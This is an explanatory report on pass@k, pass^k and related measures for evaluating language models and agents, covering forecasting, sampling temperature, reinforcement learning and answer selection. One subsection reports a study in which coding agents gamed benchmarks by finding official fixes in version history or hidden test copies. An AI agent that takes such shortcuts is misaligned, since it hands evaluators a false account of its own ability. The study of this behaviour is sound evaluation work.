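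The narrow ranges in the last column, for 64 attempts per task, assume that the counts are known exactly. A benchmark with 128 tasks gives only a rough estimate of them. Singh and Singh tested the simple bound with sampling error included, using 16 attempts at each of 128 MATH tasks. For the 8B model, the bound typically allowed any pass@1,000 from 58% to almost 100%.

They then checked how the Beta-binomial forecast did on the same data, fitting it to the exact counts for n = 64. They adjusted each task's observed success rate slightly so that none was exactly zero, which changes the measured values a little:

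| Benchmark and Llama 3 model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts, measured | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| Programming contests, 70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |

All four forecasts of pass@1,000 are within about 4 points of the measured value, which supports Kazdan and colleagues' case for the method. But on the school mathematics problems, the forecast of the unsolved share is about 200 times too low. One of those problems had a success rate of 0.13%, and all the others had rates above 20%. A Beta distribution fitted to so many easy problems assigns almost no probability to one that hard. This underestimate matters more than the small error in pass@1,000 to a developer who wants to know whether any request will still be refused after thousands of tries.

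A forecasting method's accuracy at one k is also weak evidence of its accuracy at a much larger k. Tironi and colleagues' good results at k = 60 depend mainly on tasks that a model can solve within tens of attempts, whereas pass@10,000 also depends on tasks with p near 0.0001. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even their 10,000 attempts per task can't measure success rates below 0.0001, and that developers may need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude larger.

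Statisticians face a similar problem when they predict how many new species further sampling will find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) assumes a power-law tail when the additional sample is large, as earlier researchers did.

Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators publish a forecast separately from the direct estimates for k up to n, along with the range that the counts allow and a test of the forecast on attempts not used to fit it. For this test, an evaluator could make a few thousand attempts at a random subset of tasks. When a conclusion depends on pass@k at a particular large k, it is safer to make that many attempts at every task, as some studies of reinforcement learning have done for k up to 4,096.

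## What pass@8 adds to pass@1

Pass@1 is a model's average probability of solving each task in a benchmark on one attempt, so models with very different strengths can have the same score. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 30%. With eight attempts at each task, the first model solves about 94% of the tasks, while the second still solves 30%.

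Milletarì and Kundu describe pass@k as measuring whether retries can turn a failure on a task into a success. Retries don't help on tasks the model always solves or never solves, so pass@8 depends on how the single-attempt success rate p is spread over the tasks as well as on its mean.

### How far apart the two scores can be

If pass@1 is m, then

m ≤ pass@8 ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^8

These limits come from applying the simple bound on unsolved tasks, given in the discussion of forecasts, to a single attempt. A model reaches the lower limit only if every p is 0 or 1, and the upper limit only if p is the same on every task.

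| pass@1 | Lowest possible pass@8 | Highest possible pass@8 | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 33.7% | 28.7 points |
| 10% | 10% | 57.0% | 47.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 94.2% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 49.6 |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 10.0 |

The gap between pass@1 and pass@8 is at most about 65 points, which is possible only when pass@1 is about 26%. A model with a pass@1 of 90% has a gap of at most 10 points, however its successes are spread across problems. If the gap shrinks as a model improves, that may be only because pass@1 is closer to 100%.

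Two attempts per task are enough to estimate the variance of p. Since 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², pass@2 equals 2m minus the mean of p², which gives

variance of p = 1 − (1 − m)² − pass@2

The variance is therefore the upper limit of pass@2 minus its actual value. When pass@1 is 30%, that limit is 51%. The model with the same 30% chance on every task has a pass@2 of 51% and a variance of zero. The all-or-nothing model has a pass@2 of 30% and a variance of 0.21, the largest possible with this mean. Pass@8 adds information because models with the same mean and variance can still differ in the shape of the distribution, as in the earlier example with 800 tasks.

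The gap between pass@8 and pass@1 is the chance that the first attempt at a randomly chosen task fails and at least one of the next seven succeeds. A task that the model solves with probability p on each attempt contributes (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which is 7 percentage points at p = 0.01, 47 at p = 0.1, 65 at p = 0.26, 50 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9. A large gap therefore comes mostly from tasks that the model already solves fairly often, and is weak evidence about the tasks it is least likely to solve.

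### When two models change places

One model can score higher than another at k = 1 but lower at k = 8. In this example, 40% of the tasks are easier and 60% are harder. Model A's success probabilities are 0.95 on the easier tasks and 0.01 on the harder ones, while Model B's are 0.5 and 0.15.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 38.6% | 29.0% |
| pass@2 | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| pass@8 | 44.6% | 83.5% |
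| Groups of eight attempts with both successes and failures | 18% | 83% |

Model A is the better choice for someone who needs one answer and can't check it. With a reliable checker, Model B is usually better, provided that attempts and checks take little time and money. On the harder tasks, Model B needs almost seven attempts on average to get a success.

Model B also looks like the better starting point for RLVR. Since GRPO compares attempts at the same task, the model learns only from groups with mixed results. With eight attempts per group, the share of such groups is pass@8 minus pass^8. For a developer planning to train with groups of eight, this difference matters more than the gap between pass@8 and pass@1, and the same counts are enough to estimate it.

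Such reversals also happen in practice. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Base had a much lower pass@1 than its instruction-tuned version but overtook it as k grew. The same pattern appeared in many of the paper's comparisons, but not all.

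Pass@k curves can cross even when both come from the same model weights. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the order in which diffusion language models fill in an answer. Letting the model choose the order often gave a better pass@1 than writing from left to right, but left-to-right writing gained more from extra attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, LLaDA-Instruct solved 21.3% of HumanEval problems only when writing from left to right, and 0.6% only when choosing its own order.

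On a small benchmark, a few tasks can make models appear to change rank. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tracked pass@8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, during a short stage of RLVR. One model fell from 46.1% to 39.3%, a difference of only six tasks.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The larger k matters most where a single success is enough to do harm. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing a working attack on a computer system with each attempt. Its pass@1 is only 2%, but the chance of at least one working attack is 15% with eight attempts and 87% with 100. An attacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, so the attacker has the checker that pass@k assumes. Kazdan and colleagues' forecasts for jailbreaks address the same concern.

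A low pass@1 is not enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model could have the ability but use it unreliably. Pass@1 still reflects the real risk more closely than pass@8 when a failed attempt would alert the defenders, or when the attacker can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, as with instructions for a long laboratory procedure.

### The effect of temperature

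The gap between pass@1 and pass@8 also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature zero with exactly repeatable arithmetic, every attempt gives the same output, so there is no gap, even if the model could solve more problems at another temperature.

Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for Codex was higher for pass@100 than for pass@1. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested this with newer models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS 20B, on programming, mathematics and questions about what people in a story believe. They typically made 1,500 attempts per task at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On almost every task, p had a single peak as temperature rose. It either started at 1 at temperature zero and then fell, or started at 0, rose to a maximum and then fell.

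The temperature at that peak varied with task difficulty, so the best temperature for a whole benchmark depended on k. Orly and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide k attempts among several temperatures. For at least some values of k, this mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10%, but choosing a single temperature for each k achieved most of that gain.

Extra attempts make the most difference on tasks that need about k attempts to solve. At k = 8, these are tasks the model has roughly a 2% to 33% chance of solving on each attempt. The model solves much easier tasks at almost any reasonable sampling temperature and fails much harder ones at all of them.

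Raising k doesn't always favour a higher temperature. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, proves that it does if two conditions hold: a higher temperature must help p proportionally more, or hurt it proportionally less, on tasks with a lower p, and each pass@k score must have a single peak as the temperature changes. In one of Jeong's examples, half the tasks have p = 0.60 − 0.30t and the other half have p = 0.25 + 0.15t, where t is a temperature setting between 0 and 1. The best setting is 0 for pass@1 and about 0.64 for pass@8:

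| Setting t | pass@1 | pass@8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5% | 95.0% | 52.5 points |
| 0.64 | 37.7% | 97.6% | 59.9 points |

The model is the same in both rows, but changing the temperature widens the gap by more than 7 points. In another of Jeong's examples, the best setting t falls as k grows. A fifth of the tasks have p = 0.7 − 0.6t and the rest have p = 0.2 + 0.6t. The highest setting is best for pass@1 because it helps the larger group, but it leaves the smaller group with p = 0.1. As k grows, the smaller group matters more, and the best setting moves down towards 0.42, where all tasks have the same p.

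A comparison of two models' gaps should therefore use the same temperature for both values of k, and preferably be repeated at several temperatures. If the goal is to predict the outcome of RLVR, the temperature should match the one used in training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* warns against judging a model by its pass@1 at temperature 0 when GRPO will sample from it at temperature 1.

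### Does the gap show what training can achieve?

Many researchers read a high pass@k as a sign that a model can improve, because RLVR can make occasional successes more frequent and so raise pass@1 toward pass@k. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule of thumb based on this argument. By this rule, a model with a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@64 of 80% has plenty of room to improve through reinforcement learning, while one with a pass@64 below 1.5 times its pass@1 first needs better supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on worked solutions.

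The ratio is a poor measure for strong models. Pass@64 can't exceed 100%, so a model with a pass@1 above 67% always fails the test, even if it could still improve on a third of the tasks.

The best evidence for the general idea comes from Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They produced many versions of the same models with different amounts or selections of SFT, then trained them with GRPO. The aim was to predict which version would have the highest pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks after GRPO. The next table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the result, where 1 means the same order:

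| Model | What varied in SFT | Prediction from pass@1 | Prediction from pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Number of examples and repetitions | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Number of examples and repetitions | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 was the better predictor in every row. But the experiment compares versions of the same model and tests predictions of the score after training, not of the improvement. It therefore supports choosing the version with the highest pass@64, but doesn't show that a wider gap leads to a larger gain. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3 out of the main comparison because its versions all had similar scores after GRPO.

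*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested how well the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 on AIME 2024 predicted the improvement of seven models under standard RLVR. The researchers also trained each model to agree with its own majority answer and counted the steps until the rewards stopped matching correct answers. This count predicted the improvements at least as well as the gap did. Seven models are too few for a firm ranking of the two indicators, but the result gives no reason to prefer the gap.

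#### When a larger k doesn't help

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* found a case where both pass@1 and a larger k were misleading. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the same SFT data, then applied the same GRPO training to each version. These are the averages over three runs, on 40 programming problems:

| Passes through the SFT data | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@10 before | pass@10 after |
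|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

Before GRPO, the version with the most SFT had the highest pass@1 and pass@10, but afterwards it had the lowest pass@10. Pass@64 was also little help in predicting this, because it ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2%. Low entropy was a better warning sign. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Longer SFT had made the model's choices less varied, and GRPO then reduced the variety further.

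The paper explains the failure with a threshold for p. In groups of eight, more than half the groups contain no success at all once p is below 8.3%, the value at which pass@8 is 50%. The version with the most SFT began above this threshold, but in one run its pass@1 had fallen to 2.0% after 200 training steps. A score measured before GRPO can't show this later decline. (The threshold applies to individual tasks, so comparing it with a benchmark's pass@1 is only a rough guide when p varies widely.)

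The problem didn't arise with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which had a pass@1 of at least 35%. Its four versions ranked in the same order on pass@10 before and after GRPO. But their scores after GRPO were all between 84.1% and 88.4%, so choosing the best version would have made little difference.

These results support measuring pass@k at a larger k when checkpoints differ clearly on it, as they did in Kang and colleagues' experiments. When pass@64 is nearly the same for all the checkpoints, it can't be used to pick the best one, and entropy or a short trial of the training is more informative.

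### Training on pass@k directly

A developer who cares about success over repeated attempts can also train the model to raise pass@k. This multiplies each task's usual gradient, which raises p, by the slope of the pass@k curve. At k = 8, the slope is about 7.5 for p = 0.01 and almost zero for p = 0.9, so training shifts from tasks the model already solves reliably to those it rarely solves.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide credit among the attempts in a group. An attempt's credit is the average pass@k result of the subgroups of k that include it, minus the average for subgroups of k drawn from the other attempts. For example, in a group of four attempts with k = 2, a successful attempt gets a credit of 1 if it is the only success, 1/3 if there are two successes and 0 if there are three. The credit is 0 with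 three successes because every pair of the other attempts already contains a success. Ordinary training, with k = 1, would give credits of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 in the same three cases. Both methods then multiply these credits by k.

Their method raised pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with the earlier pass@k training method of Walder and Karkhanis. It also did better than GRPO.

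Training with pass@k objectives gave worse results on very hard problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. They trained the model on these problems with pass@k objectives for several values of k, and measured how many problems it could solve at least once in eight attempts. It solved fewer than it did after ordinary training, and the larger k was, the fewer it solved.

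The credit formula helps explain why there was no gain. If every attempt in a group fails, all credits are zero for any k. If exactly one attempt succeeds, the credits are the same for every k, apart from the common multiplier. On very hard problems, nearly every group has at most one success, so the new objective barely changes what the model learns from each group. Qu and colleagues add that pass@k training can shrink the difference in reward between correct and incorrect attempts, which would account for the decline.

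Giving the model the beginning of a human-written solution on some training attempts did help. On the original problems, with no solution text provided, pass@16 rose to 42.5%, compared with 32.9% after ordinary training on the same problems.

### Pass@k is not a ceiling

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls pass@8 an upper bound on what GRPO can achieve with groups of eight. The bound applies at most to a single batch of attempts, because the same skill usually comes up in many groups during training, and p, the model's chance of success per attempt, changes between them.

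*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives clear counterexamples. Small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding 3 to the first digit, and then had to carry out sequences of both. On new sequences, one version of Qwen3-1.7B had a pass@64 of 18.0% before GRPO and a pass@1 of 45.2% afterwards, so it was more likely to succeed in one attempt after training than in 64 attempts before.

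Even with a pass@64 of zero on the test problems, a model could still learn from training. Three models could do each operation separately but failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 test sequences. After the same GRPO training, two of them still scored zero, while Gemma-3-1B reached an average pass@1 of 47.6% over three runs. Qu then found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO. Those rare successes were enough to start the learning, but they had not shown up in the test results.

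*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) examines how many successes training needs, using very small models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In these puzzles, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool works, so the model has to learn to switch tools after repeated failures. Before training, the researchers calculated how many groups of attempts should contain at least one that switches and wins. With eight attempts per group, this is the number of groups multiplied by the average pass@8 for that skill.

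Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the skill was one in ten with about 10 expected successful groups, one in two with 35 and nine in ten with 80. When 102,400 attempts were divided into groups of 4 or 16, nine of ten runs learned the skill, but with groups of 256 only one of ten did, because there were far fewer groups. When switching was so rare that no run had learned it, four to eight times as much training led 15 of 20 runs to learn it. These numbers depend on the learning rate and model size, so they don't carry over to large language models. It is probably still true for those models that a low pass@8 can be enough if training includes many groups.

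Success can also spread between tasks. In one of these runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Training on other obstacles had taught it a general habit of switching. Measuring pass@k on each task separately would not reveal this.

How much a model improves on hard problems also depends on which other problems it trains on. In the *POPE* experiments, the same starting model reached a pass@1 of 13.6% on the hard problems after training on them alone, 8.2% after training on them with 256 easier problems, and 2.2% with about 1,000 easier problems. The model's pass@k before training was the same in all three cases, so it could not have predicted the difference at any k.

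A developer may also want to know which tasks will improve with training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined problems that two 1.5-billion-parameter models solved at most 25 times in 256 attempts. Separate reinforcement learning runs tended to improve performance on the same problems, and the results of models that others had already trained predicted those improvements better than any signal available before training. Moving from pass@1 to pass@8 can't help predict which tasks will improve, because a task's pass@8 always rises with its pass@1, so both scores rank tasks in the same order.

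## When one success in k attempts is weak evidence

A model can succeed once in k attempts at a task it can't really do. It may guess the answer or submit wrong work that the checker accepts. Each extra attempt is another chance for this to happen, so luck and checker errors usually inflate pass@8 more than pass@1.

### Guessing

Someone who picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time on one try, and right at least once in eight tries 1 − 0.75^8 = 90% of the time. The effect depends on how many answers are possible:

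| Equally likely answers | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (a typical multiple-choice question) | 25% | 90.0% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 23.8% | 88.6% |
| 1,000 (AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Guessing also hides differences between models. Suppose one model knows the answers to 70% of four-option questions, another knows 50%, and both guess on the rest. Their pass@1 scores are 77.5% and 62.5%, but their pass@8 scores are 97% and 95%. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which introduces a training method for reasoning, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison.

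Questions without listed options can have the same problem. A different paper also called *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model's pass@k reached 100% at 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among those 30 values would reach 98.7% with 128 attempts, so the perfect score is almost no evidence about the model's reasoning.

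Requiring repeated success removes most of this luck. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser facing five options gets ten out of ten right about once in ten million times. But a model that always picks the first of four options will still be right every time on about a quarter of the questions, unless the evaluator shuffles the options between attempts.

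### Checkers that accept wrong work

Suppose a checker wrongly passes 2% of attempts at tasks the model can't solve. If the error rate is the same on every task, the checker will mark 15% of those tasks as solved with eight attempts per task, and 73% with 64 attempts. If the checker instead accepts any answer on 2% of those tasks and makes no mistakes on the others, it will mark 2% of them as solved for any k.

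Retrying until an attempt passes the tests doesn't filter out wrong attempts that also pass. If 1% of attempts at a task are correct and another 2% are wrong but pass, only a third of the accepted attempts are correct, however many the model makes. The measured pass@8 is 21.6%, but the chance that at least one of the eight attempts is correct is 7.7%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that on two sets of short programming tasks, weaker models had more wrong programs pass the tests, so a weak model could not catch up with a sufficiently strong one by resampling. When accepting a wrong program was penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

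Mathematics has a similar problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with manual marking and found a gap that persisted as the number of attempts grew. False passes were more common on harder benchmarks, which is where a large k adds most of its successes. (Researchers in the dispute over RLVR have therefore also checked the reasoning behind correct answers.)

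### Unearned passes by agents

An agent that can run commands may also find the answer instead of working it out. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five agent benchmarks. Language models read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had earned its pass. They treated a pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it, and counted it as a violation only if the agent had deliberately exploited the benchmark. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and agreed on 31. The automatic verdict matched theirs on all 31.

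The highest violation rates were on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes in real code repositories. Agents often found the official fix in the repository's version history. In the next table, the percentages are shares of tasks that all the compared models from the same company had passed, except that the newest model in each group has a smaller set:

| Model | Attempts per task | Passed tasks compared | Violations | All unearned passes |
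|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 49 | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 49 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 | 0% | 4% |

Access to the network and to the version history differed between evaluations, so these rates don't measure the models' honesty. A task counted as a violation if any passing attempt was a violation. Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task and Fable 5 had only one, so the rise from 24% to 73% probably understates the difference. The violation rate also depends heavily on the benchmark, since no model exceeded 4% on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use.

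A shortcut raises pass@k in the same way a lucky guess does, because it can happen on any attempt. If an agent can't do a task itself but finds the official solution in 10% of its attempts, its pass@8 on that task is 57%.

Repeated attempts help find such leaks, because reaching the hidden solution even once proves that a leak exists. After Luo and colleagues blocked the recorded route to the solution in one task, repeating the old commands no longer worked. But in one of seven new attempts, the model found a copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the system.

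### Replaying a recorded success

Even a legitimate high pass@k can fail to carry over to a slightly different version of the task. D'Oro and colleagues showed this with a script of about one megabyte. For each task, the script stores the clicks and keystrokes from one successful attempt by a leading model, then repeats them regardless of what is on the screen.

The script has something to replay if at least one of k recorded attempts succeeded, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the task always starts from the same state and the software always responds in the same way, the replay then works every time. The script's average score is therefore exactly the source model's pass@k. The measured scores were:

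| Benchmark | Starting states | Source model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop computer) | Fixed | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone apps, 96 tasks) | Fixed | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone apps) | Varied | 45.7% | 6.9% |

DigiWorld, which D'Oro and colleagues built, varies the data in each app, its visual theme and the screen on which the task begins. A recorded tap may then land on the wrong button or select the wrong contact. Replaying a stored success can therefore fail, so the equality with pass@k no longer holds. The script still completed a few simple tasks, such as logging out, where the button was always in the same place.

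D'Oro and colleagues' result shows that a benchmark with fixed starting states can't distinguish an agent that reads the screen from one that repeats a recording. They conclude that pass@k on such benchmarks measures the capacity to memorise rather than the agent's ability. That goes too far, because the source model had to work out the successful actions before the script could copy them.

### When retries have practical value

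Storing a successful attempt for reuse can be legitimate. A program that solves a problem can be run on new inputs, although a recording of clicks works only as long as the app stays the same. Pass@k reflects practical value only if failed attempts do no harm and there is a way to identify the successful one.

A machine-checked proof meets both conditions. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, and the proof checker identifies a valid proof as soon as the model produces one. The model doesn't need to find the proof again, so one success in 10,000 attempts is enough, provided that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician wanted to prove.

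One success in k attempts is weak evidence when a failed attempt can't be undone or may go unnoticed, and both are usually true when an agent changes a customer's records. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that talks to a simulated customer and then changes a shop's or airline's database. The shop's rules allow a pending order to be modified or cancelled only once, so an agent that changes the wrong item can't simply try again. The benchmark starts each trial from the same database, which lets an evaluator measure pass@8, but a real shop can't undo a mistaken order change by resetting its records. The customer may also not notice the error.

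In less extreme cases, the decision depends on how much damage a failure does. An agent that can recognise success and stops as soon as it succeeds makes, on average, (1 − p)/p failed attempts for every success. With p = 0.1 and up to eight attempts per task, it succeeds on 57% of tasks and makes an average of 5.1 failed attempts per task, or nine per success. Retrying is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than nine times the damage from a failure. That ratio is the same for every k, so if retrying isn't worthwhile, allowing more attempts can't make it so.

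*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues that engineers run a coding agent once and need it to work, rather than running it fifty times and picking the best result. That is a fair objection to pass@50 as a measure of everyday use. Still, several runs can be worthwhile if each one works on its own copy of the code and there are good tests for choosing between the results.

### How much of pass@k survives the choice

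Even when failures are harmless, a user benefits only if the correct attempt is the one selected. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) measures a selection method by how much of the gap between pass@1 and pass@k it recovers. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, provides the data to calculate this for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Qwen3.6-35B wrote five programs per problem, and each method had to choose one. The experiment covered 2,888 such choices, from three runs over about 960 problems:

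| Method of choosing | Score | Share of the gap recovered | Failures fixed | Correct programs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 72.3% | none | none | none |
| A smaller model from another family | 74.3% | 17% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 23% | 80 | 2 |
| A model from the same family | 75.8% | 30% | 199 | 98 |
| The problem's public tests | 80.5% | 69% | 235 | 0 |
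| Perfect choice (pass@5) | 84.1% | 100% | 339 | 0 |

The model from the same family fixed more than half of the fixable failures but replaced 98 correct programs with wrong ones. The public tests did much better because their verdicts matched the official ones on 93% of programs, compared with 53% for model-written tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all five answers were the same 88% of the time. Pass@5 was only 3 points above the first attempt, and letting a model choose an answer lowered the score by 1.7 points.

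The share recovered was similar for an agent. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent attempted each Terminal-Bench V2 task five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one attempt. The score rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. Pass@5 was 92.1%, so this recovered 38% of the possible gain, or about three of eight extra tasks on the 89-task benchmark.

#### Voting

Voting needs no tests, but the correct answer must be more common than any single wrong answer. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) gave several small models 16 attempts per question. When at least one attempt was correct, the vote still chose a wrong answer 2% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. They also reanalysed Brown and colleagues' samples from Llama-3-70B on MATH and found that pass@k rose from 80.0% at 16 attempts to 95.2% at 1,024, while voting accuracy stayed near 60%.

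The distribution of wrong answers affects the accuracy of a vote but not pass@k. In one of Li and Li's examples, an attempt is correct with probability 0.3, wrong with probability 0.6 and gives no answer otherwise. If every wrong attempt gives the same answer, a vote over 16 attempts is right 7.4% of the time. If the wrong attempts are spread evenly over 32 answers, the vote is right 88.7% of the time. Pass@16 is 99.7% in both cases. On a word-sorting task, Li and Li spread out the wrong answers by presenting the words in a different order on each attempt. The vote's accuracy rose by 21 points, although single attempts were no more accurate.

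A large gap between voting and pass@k can also come from guessing. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B answered 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 32 times each. Voting accuracy was 22.4 points below pass@32 for Llama and 10.8 points below for Qwen. With only four options, 32 attempts will often include the right answer by luck, so these gaps overstate how much knowledge a better selection method could recover.

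### Requiring every attempt to succeed

When every attempt needs to succeed, pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is more informative than pass@k because it measures the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a single task it equals p^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. An agent with p = 0.7 has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.3^8 = 99.99% but a pass^8 of 0.7^8 = 5.8%.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, along with its unbiased estimator:

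unbiased estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 12 successes in 16 attempts and k = 8, the share is 495/12,870 = 3.8%. If there are fewer than k successes, the estimate is 0. The estimator is unbiased for the same reason as the pass@k estimator.

In the original experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its success probability had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or 1.9%. The actual figure was higher because the agent handled some tasks very reliably and others poorly. Pass^8 covers eight repetitions of the same request, so it doesn't measure the chance of handling eight different requests drawn at random without a mistake, which is still 1.9%.

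#### Recent evidence on reliability

Agents newer than GPT-4o have the same weakness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Accuracy improved considerably over those two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. That score combines consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

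Consistency between runs remained low for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues measure it for each task as (2p − 1)², with the observed success rate in place of p. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over tasks, this measure is directly related to the two scores discussed here:

consistency = 1 − 2 × (pass@2 − pass^2)

Using only five attempts per task overestimates consistency on average. For example, a task with p = 0.5 gets an average of 0.2 instead of 0. The small number of attempts therefore can't explain the low scores. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but a model that fails every time also gets a consistency of 1, so this is not necessarily a strength.

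Consistency matters more when no one reviews a model's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts on its own.

### The share of tasks solved reliably

Pass@k and pass^k each reduce the whole range of success probabilities to one number. Dragoi and colleagues propose choosing a required success rate τ and reporting Cover@τ, the share of tasks with p of at least τ. The two models from the earlier example both have a pass@1 of 50%, but one has p = 0.5 on every task, while the other always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The first model covers 100% of the tasks at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.8, while the second covers 50% at both.

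Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

The weight is the slope of the pass@k curve. At k = 1 it is the same for every τ. At k = 8, 83% of the weight falls on success rates below 0.2, and only 0.4% on rates above 0.5. Pass@8 therefore measures almost entirely which tasks the model can solve occasionally. For pass^k the weight is kτ^(k−1), so at k = 8 half of it falls on success rates above 0.917.

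Dragoi and colleagues compared several reinforcement learning methods on integration problems from Reasoning Gym, which generates tasks automatically. These are three of them, including KL-Cov, which is designed to keep the model's choices varied:

| Training method | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |

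GRPO had the highest pass@1 and the most problems solved in at least 20% of attempts, but the fewest solved in at least 80%. The pass@1 scores differed by less than 2 points, so they would show little of this pattern on their own.

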